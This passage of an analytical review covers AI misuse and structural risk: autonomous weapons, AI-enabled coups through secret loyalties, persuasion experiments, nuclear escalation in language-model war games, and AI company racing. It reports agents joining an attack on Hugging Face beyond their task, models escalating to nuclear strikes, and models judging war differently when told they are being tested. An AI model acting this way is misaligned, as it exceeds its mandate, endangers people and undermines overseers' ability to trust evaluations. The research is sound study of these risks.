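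Water systems are mostly local, so an attack on one city's system leaves the next city's intact. Officials can test the water, warn residents and send tankers. For an attack on water to be catastrophic, many cities would have to lose safe water at once, for longer than emergency supplies could last. An attack on banks kills nobody directly. To be catastrophic, it would have to stop payments for so long that food, fuel and medicine no longer moved, while governments failed to restore the records, extend credit or ration supplies.

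*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin's review for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a hypothetical virus that spreads from one country's banks through AI systems worldwide. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services, but even then experts slowly rebuild. It is hard to see how a cyberattack alone could cause extinction. Such an attack would be most dangerous during a war or a pandemic, when the people who would normally repair the damage might be unable to reach it.

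### Weapons that need no operators

Russell has argued for years that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. A rifle needs someone to aim it, so killing a million people with rifles takes an army and the people who train, feed and command it. If weapons find their own targets, one person can launch as many as he can buy. Russell and the Future of Life Institute dramatised the idea in *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down politicians and students because of their views. Unlike a nuclear bomb, such weapons would leave buildings standing and could single out an ethnic group or a political party.

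The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far. Both sides build drones by the million, which shows states can mass-produce cheap flying weapons. But people still pilot most of them, and many are jammed or miss. Brundage and colleagues also expected terrorists to turn commercial drones and robots into weapons. Terrorists have done so with drones, though usually with a person at the controls.

The main obstacle to autonomous drones is hardware, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, a short summary of Martin's review. The need for hardware limits a terrorist group much more than a state with factories, and it also limits how many people drones could kill. A pathogen copies itself, but an attacker who wanted to kill a million people with small drones might need several million of them. To cause extinction, someone would have to keep building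 weapons and delivering them to every inhabited place while the world economy collapsed. Genocide by a government or a militia is much more plausible. However terrible, it would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years. They left open whether the rules would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states had wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop"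 after some delegations objected even to "negotiate".

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross considered it a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people directly. Prohibiting weapons that target people would directly address the danger Russell describes, because mass killing of this kind depends on mass production, which is difficult to hide. The ban would achieve much less if the largest producers, which are the states that have resisted it, did not join.

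### Seizing power without soldiers

Autonomous weapons could also help a dictator at home. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A plotter whose weapons and ministries ran on obedient AI would not depend on soldiers and officials to carry out orders.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this idea in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They identify three ways in which advanced AI would make it easier for a small group to seize power:

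- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who may refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- An insider could give AI systems a secret loyalty that stays hidden until it is needed. Systems that help to build their successors might pass it on.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

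A president could use these advantages to dismantle the checks on his power, officers could use them in a military coup, and a company could use them to build enough force to challenge the state. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and outside experts to inspect it for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems, so that no small group controls them alone.

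Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the evidence is indirect. The attack on Hugging Face is a discouraging example. Hundreds of agents joined in although they generally understood that it was outside their task, and someone plotting a coup would want agents that behave this way.

One objection is that armies and ministries still depend on people and are slow to change, which should give courts, legislatures and journalists years to act. Davidson and his co-authors can answer that rivalry between states may speed up the change, and that safeguards have to be in place before the machines are deployed. Another objection is that several companies have models of similar ability, so a plotter's opponents would have good AI too. This makes it less likely that one company could overpower a state. It is little protection against a president who already commands the army, because having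 similar chatbots would not give his opponents weapons to match his.

The plotter would also have to rely on an army of machines to keep obeying through a civil war, and OpenAI has struggled to keep its agents within the limits of even a programming task. If Yudkowsky is right about misalignment, the coup would end with the machines in charge. But poor control also makes secret loyalties harder to rule out, because inspectors can't reliably predict what a model will do. The proposed remedy is an AI that refuses unlawful orders, but it could misjudge which orders are unlawful and disobey a legitimate government in an emergency.

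A dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe only if it became both permanent and worldwide, since humanity can recover from a dictatorship in one country. AI might well help make a dictatorship permanent. Dictatorships have often ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or the people revolted, and machines that kept enforcing the same orders could make all of these matter less. Conquering the world is harder, since other states have armies and AI of their own, and some have nuclear weapons.

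Martin considers permanent worldwide totalitarianism implausible because totalitarian states are rare, and thinks a slight increase in authoritarianism is more likely. But the past rarity of totalitarian states is only moderately reassuring, because Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI would remove one obstacle to sustaining them.

### Persuading millions

A would-be ruler might prefer to use AI to win people over. Brundage and colleagues predicted convincing fake videos and automated propaganda tailored to each reader. People can now produce both cheaply, but whether either changes many minds is less clear.

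In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Talking to the AI moved people about 13 points towards the position it argued for, compared with a chat about something non-political. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. After practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, they moved people 9.7 points, but the improvement could be due to chance.

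In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. People mostly could not tell which claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. But among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

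*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied a situation closer to everyday life. The researchers assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points.

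These points are a different unit from those in the British experiments, where people placed themselves on a scale, but the two studies are compatible. AI can be very persuasive once someone has agreed to a debate, but people seldom agree to one. During the 2026 American midterm campaign, one Democratic firm used AI to send over 3 million texts and got about 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Even if every text had gone to a different voter and every conversation had worked as well as those in the British experiments, the average recipient would have moved by only about 0.15 points on the 100-point scale.

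*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI is persuading people in the real world as it does in studies. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion. Some persuasion may be going unnoticed. A covert campaign that moved an electorate by one point could decide a close election but would be very hard to detect in the results.

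The company that runs a popular chatbot is in the best position to attempt mass persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues worry that suppliers can decide which positions their models promote. That could do great damage to a democracy. But persuasion alone does not kill or subdue people, and rival parties can use the same technology. It would be most dangerous as part of a coup, where the plotters might only need to persuade a few hundred officers and officials not to resist for several days.

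### How the dangers compare

Martin scored a range of scenarios on how likely they are to happen and how likely they would then be to cause an existential catastrophe. He left out takeovers by AI itself, and he admits that the scores rest on intuition. The table gives his overall verdicts.

| Kind of catastrophe | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| War that AI makes more likely or more destructive | Moderate | High |
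| Permanent worldwide totalitarianism | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay, such as collapsing infrastructure or the spread of cheap weapons | High | Moderate to low |

He also sorted eight weapons technologies by how soon they could become a serious danger. Biological weapons and cyberattacks come first, because they depend mostly on software and face few other barriers. Autonomous drones, automated command of strategic forces and faster weapons research come next. Advanced nuclear arms, weapons made of microscopic machines and weapons in orbit are the most distant.

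The attacks of autumn 2026 support his timing for cyberattacks. Grouping them with biological weapons is more questionable, because pandemic deaths, unlike network damage, can't be reversed, and computer viruses don't infect people. Cyberattacks are more likely to cause serious harm in the next few years, but engineered disease could more plausibly cause extinction.

Martin has a good case for ranking war above the other categories. Most of the obstacles that hold back a terrorist group are much smaller for a great power at war, which can build millions of drones and attack an enemy's power stations while bombs keep repair crews away. It also has thousands of people to build the weapons and carry out the attacks, most of whom will believe they are defending their country.

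## How could AI raise the risk of nuclear war and other existing dangers?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, even if it would not cause one itself, much as lack of exercise is a risk factor for heart disease. His main example is war between great powers. Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guessed that a tenth of that risk would disappear if everyone were sure the great powers would not fight each other.

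AI could be a risk factor for nuclear war, and even a small effect might matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. The chance of war within 30 years is then 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If AI raises the yearly chance to 1.5%, the 30-year chance becomes 1 − 0.985³⁰, or about 36%. Nobody could detect such a change from the historical record, because eighty years without nuclear war would be unsurprising at either rate.

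AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by affecting just one step on the way to it. For example, a yearly risk of 1% could come from a 20% chance of a serious crisis between nuclear powers, a 25% chance that the crisis leads to fighting and a 20% chance that the fighting turns nuclear. If AI raised only the chance that a crisis leads to fighting, to 37.5%, the yearly risk would be 1.5%. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a more detailed model of this kind, in which AI makes crises between great powers more likely to end in fighting because events move faster than diplomats can.

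A nuclear war would probably not be an existential catastrophe. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the century. If AI raised that risk in the same proportion as in the invented example, it would add about 0.04 percentage points. The added risk of mass death would be much larger. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. A great-power war would also encourage states to develop new weapons and discourage them from cooperating, which helps explain why Ord attributes more existential risk to such wars than to nuclear weapons alone.

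The older limits on nuclear weapons are also weakening. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and that China's build-up has made it a third major nuclear power.

### False alarms and less time to check them

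On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

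The case shows that warning systems can make serious mistakes, but not whether AI would make more of them. A program that compared satellite and radar data might have dismissed the alarm sooner. But the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) quotes a warning from John Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that using AI to combine many sources "may create false confidence" in what leaders see. There is no public record of AI causing a nuclear false alarm.

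Better detection can't fully solve the problem, because real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and a detector that never misses an attack gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. Then about 99% of its alarms will be false. Engineers also have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train a system on, so they must rely on tests and simulations.

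A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take much less. The concern is that AI will speed up the fighting and decisions that come before a launch. It does not shorten the flight itself, and faster analysis could give leaders more of that time to think. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on its recommendations. He also said researchers still lack concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

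A government worried about losing its leaders in a surprise attack might let machines decide to retaliate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand", a system built to launch a counterattack if a nuclear strike killed or cut off the country's commanders. Most accounts say it still needed officers in a bunker to act. Automated retaliation may reduce the pressure to launch early, since leaders know it will follow even if they die, but it also makes the consequences of a machine error far worse. War on the Rocks, a defence website, speculates that a country like Russia could one day automate nuclear use.

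### Weapons that can no longer hide

Nuclear deterrence depends on the victim of a first strike being able to hit back. States therefore hide some of their missiles on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. If an enemy could find and destroy all of these missiles, the state that owns them would have a reason to fire them early in a crisis, before losing them.

AI can already search satellite images and sonar recordings faster than people can, but finding some launchers is much easier than finding all of them. Suppose a state has ten hidden nuclear launchers and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would then have only a 35% chance of destroying all ten. If the chance for each launcher rose to 99%, the chance of destroying all ten would be 90%. Even with near-perfect methods, then, the attacker would face a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation.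 During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks, and investigators could not confirm that they had destroyed a single one.

The launchers' chances of being detected might not be independent, because a breakthrough in detection could expose all of them at once. Rendall and colleagues report a related worry that AI could make missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon doubts both, arguing that states could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A defender might try decoys or quieter submarines, for example. But, as Rendall and colleagues point out, a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could also make a government quick to fire. AI could therefore weaken deterrence even if it worked less well than people expect.

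### Hacking and the fear of falling behind

Hackers have used AI to break into government computers, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used it to enter a nuclear command system. A hacker could cause a disaster without launching a missile. False data could make an attack seem under way, and disabling communications could look like preparation for one. Even spying is risky, because a government that finds an intruder in its command network can't easily tell whether they came to read messages or block them. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems, so both sides could expect to win. AI may also help defenders find weaknesses in these systems first, as it does in other software.

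The most speculative danger is that a state might attack because it fears a rival's lead in AI. If leaders believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world, they might go to war rather than submit later. Historians since Thucydides have blamed wars on fear of a rising power, and Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear facilities to stop it from getting a bomb. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches humans at most mental work. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

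No country has gone to war over AI, and countries have good reasons not to. An attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres could bring nuclear retaliation, and the rival might have copies of its models elsewhere. Spies might also steal a breakthrough before it gave anyone a lasting advantage. But outsiders can't count AI abilities the way they count missiles, so either side could easily overestimate the other's lead.

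### Language models in war games

Researchers have tried to find out how AI might behave in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of the same model control eight imaginary countries. Over 14 turns, each country could negotiate, build up its army, attack or, if it had nuclear weapons, use them. The researchers repeated the game with five models and three starting situations.

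All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose nuclear strikes in about 0.1 to 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions chose them in about 7% of its actions, and once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." That training evidently made nuclear strikes much rarer, but it did not stop escalation.

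Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer and more realistic contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and secretly chose its real one, which could be different. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

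At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 seemed cautious in games with no deadline and lost all of them. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75%. A safety test without a deadline would have missed this behaviour. But the games with deadlines also involved different crises, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The instructions also gave leaders personalities, including one described as unpredictable, which may explain some of Gemini's talk about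 the advantages of seeming mad.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much less escalatory results by asking for one recommendation at a time. Eight models answered questions based on 151 scenarios, producing about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22% of responses. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so newer models cannot fully explain the difference. A game, unlike a single question, gives each side an opponent to beat and many chances to use nuclear weapons.

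When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of responses) than when advising the United States (10%). That gap may reflect real differences in policy, since some countries openly threaten early nuclear use.

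Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Their average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added one sentence saying they were being tested for alignment with human values. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned about the same crisis in Japanese than in English.

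These experiments show that a model's advice can change for reasons unrelated to the crisis, which is a serious defect in an adviser. They don't measure how likely a real government is to start a nuclear war. The models faced no real losses, and they may have treated some scenarios as fiction or as games to win. Few of the studies include people for comparison, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with teams of students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. But the students also chose harsher actions as the exercises went on, so escalation in a war game is not always unique to AI.

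### Keeping people in the decision

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements in favour of human control over nuclear weapons by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. A human "in the loop" must approve an attack before it happens, while a human "on the loop" can only step in to stop one. The seven states have not agreed on definitions, and no talks are under way on how to enforce the principle. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that each country has its own understanding of "human control".

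In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have all endorsed human control in their own words but voted against the resolution, evidently because they prefer commitments they can interpret for themselves.

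Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that on 4 December the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted their conference.

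These promises make it less likely that a government will hand a launch decision to a machine, but they do much less to stop a president from approving a launch because an AI system has misread the evidence. Petrov was useful because he had his own reasons to doubt the satellites. If AI had also prepared the radar report and the intelligence summary, a person in his position might have had no independent way to check the satellites.

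### Could AI make the world safer?

AI could also lower the risk of war. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) suggests using it for maintenance and to help people oversee nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues mention monitoring arms control agreements, correcting leaders' misjudgements and creating enough wealth to ease conflicts over resources. Some of these uses also carry risks. For example, a system that can count another country's missile launchers to verify a treaty could also help find them for an attack.

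Outside war, AI could help people detect outbreaks, develop vaccines or spot an asteroid in time to deflect it. Its effect on the climate is less clear. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity and would roughly double their consumption by 2030, but AI can also help engineers run power grids and design better batteries. Climate change is unlikely to kill everyone directly, but is more plausible as another risk factor, since droughts and failed harvests can weaken states and add to conflicts between them.

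In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky considered which dangerous technologies people should want first, mainly comparing AI with advanced nanotechnology, machines that could build things atom by atom and perhaps copy themselves. He wanted safe AI to come first, other things being equal. He feared that nanotechnology would produce weapons before defences, as guns came centuries before bulletproof vests. A safe superintelligence could help people develop those defences, but he could not see how nanotechnology would make AI safer. It might provide enormous computers, which would make AI easier to build but no easier to build safely.

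An example with invented numbers shows why the argument does not justify haste. Suppose people have an 80% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence and a 90% chance of surviving nanotechnology, and that safe AI would raise the second figure to 99%.

| Order | Survive AI | Survive nanotechnology | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| AI first | 80% | 99% | 79% |
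| AI first, but rushed | 70% | 99% | 69% |

Building AI first improves the odds, but the advantage disappears if hurrying makes the AI even moderately less safe.

Accelerationists think delay is the greater danger. Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths it could have prevented. A similar argument holds that each year without a safe superintelligence is another year of exposure to existential dangers it might remove. Ord put the existential risk over the century at about one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in a thousand for nuclear war and one in 10,000 for all natural causes. Spread evenly, these add up to roughly one in 3,000 a year. Even if a safe superintelligence could remove all of that risk, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the existential risk from AI itself by more than about 0.03 percentage points.

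Ord's figures are guesses, and a delay reduces the risk from AI only if people use the time to make it safer. The calculation also counts only existential catastrophe. About 60 million people die every year, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive, and who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases, has a much stronger reason to hurry. But a program that designs vaccines or tracks asteroids does not have to outperform humans at nearly everything, so people could have many of these benefits without building a superintelligence.

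## Can competition and many smaller failures add up to a catastrophe?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that blaming harm on a terrorist who used AI to make a weapon, or on a machine that malfunctioned, describes only the last step before the harm. Competition may have made careful people hurry long before that. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such risks structural because they come from the incentives and institutions around a technology. In many situations, they argue, changing one person's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. As with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the danger built up than what set it off.

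In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Investigators found that the backup driver had been looking at her phone. A more attentive driver might have prevented this crash, but the engineers would still have been under the same pressure.

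Structural harm doesn't require a mistake. Europe's trains worked as intended before the First World War and nobody misused them, but on one account, the railway timetables were so interlocked that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much this mattered.

In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), AI researcher David Krueger argues that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. He thinks the word "accident" makes the result sound unforeseeable and excuses the developers, while "misuse" suggests a villain.

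In a reply to Krueger's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. Another commenter said that newcomers tend to assume existential risk means somebody using AI to kill everyone on purpose, so they need a word for catastrophes that nobody intends. Krueger answered that he minds the words "accident" and "misuse" less than the habit of treating them as the only options.

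A disaster can be both an accident and structural, because "accident" describes how it happens, while incentives help explain why competent people let it happen. The distinction matters most when people choose a remedy, since better engineering at one company does little to reduce the competitive pressure on all companies.

### A race between two companies

A game with invented numbers shows how a race can make sensible companies reckless. Two companies want to build a very powerful AI, and each can be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and a disaster takes 100 from each company, whoever caused it. The chance of disaster is 2% if both are careful, 12% if one is fast and 25% if both are fast. If they choose the same pace, they are equally likely to win, but a fast company has an 80% chance of beating a careful one.

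A fast company facing a careful one can therefore expect 0.88 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.12 × 100 = 58.4. The other results are calculated the same way.

| Choices | Disaster costs each company 100 | Disaster costs each company 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 47 each | 39 each |
| One fast, one careful | 58.4 to the fast, 5.6 to the careful | 10.4 to the fast, −42.4 to the careful |
| Both fast | 12.5 each | −87.5 each |

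When a disaster means a loss of 100, each company does better by going fast whatever its rival does. If the rival goes slowly, going fast raises the company's expected payoff from 47 to 58.4, and if the rival goes fast, it raises it from 5.6 to 12.5. So both go fast and expect 12.5 each, although they could expect 47 each if both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the AI companies.

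When a disaster is counted as a loss of 500, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does. With these inputs, that holds for any loss above 214, while speed is the better choice whatever the rival does if the loss is below about 153. This is a problem for the view that competition alone will lead companies to cause extinction. Extinction would kill the executives and their families too, so they should count it as far worse than losing a race.

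They may still race if they underestimate the danger. Suppose a disaster costs 500, but a company believes that each chance of disaster is a fifth of its true size. If its rival is careful, the company will expect a payoff of about 66 from going fast and 48 from being careful, so it will go fast. This raises the real chance of disaster from 2% to 12%, even if the rival judges the danger correctly and stays careful.

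### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI between any number of teams. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, and the AI is safe with probability s. Abilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, so when μ is larger, winning depends more on ability and less on skipping precautions.

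The model also includes "enmity", e, which measures how much a team would hate to see a rival succeed. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, n teams will settle on a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that is 1 or more. The table applies the model's formulas with μ set to 1.

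| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any abilities | If each knows only its own | If all abilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely here, though extra teams can make it less likely in one case, when each team knows only its own ability and skill matters a great deal. In the two-company game, raising the harm a disaster does from 100 to 500 is equivalent to lowering enmity from 0.5 to about 0.17, because losing to a rival then seems mild by comparison.

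In the model, the race surprisingly becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. AI companies know a good deal about one another from public models and test scores. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A race this close would be dangerous in the model. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust one another and agree to slow down.

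None of these percentages is a forecast. The model has a single prize, each team chooses its level of safety once, and precautions always slow a team down. Real companies also have to worry about regulators and about customers who won't buy a product they can't trust.

### Are the companies racing?

Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest documentary evidence. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a weaker promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which the company feared that less cautious rivals would take the lead if it paused alone.

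Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its serious competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not commit to doing so. It also admits that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

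Competition was one of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for easing its safety restrictions. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. But one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

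In the two-company game, a company that slows down alone cuts the chance of disaster from 25% to 12%, so everyone else gains from its restraint. Anthropic's argument depends on a different assumption, that being among the leaders makes other companies' AI safer too. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". To encourage it, he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

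Jacob Coxon rejected this reasoning when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to Prothom Alo, he wrote that the companies were "locked in a race to get there first" and that Anthropic believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

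Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before he owned any of its shares, so he gave up money to speak out. But he also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what the company would do as competitive pressure grew. His resignation is therefore good evidence that some insiders fear the race, but weak evidence that Anthropic had already compromised safety because of it.

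Companies have also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose by about 7%, whereas in a simple race the delay should have made them fall. The rise is hard to interpret, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend.

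A six-week pause is a significant loss of time when rivals are a few months apart. Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and made up for part of the lost time. The pause shows that a leading company can accept some delay for the sake of caution, but not that it would let a rival get clearly ahead. Amodei wants a law that would slow everyone down.

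Countries face the same problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that a government can use regulation and the courts to change the incentives of companies at home, but governments have no authority above them to do the same. Trump has said he does not want restrictions that would put the United States second to China.

### Accidents that organisations cause

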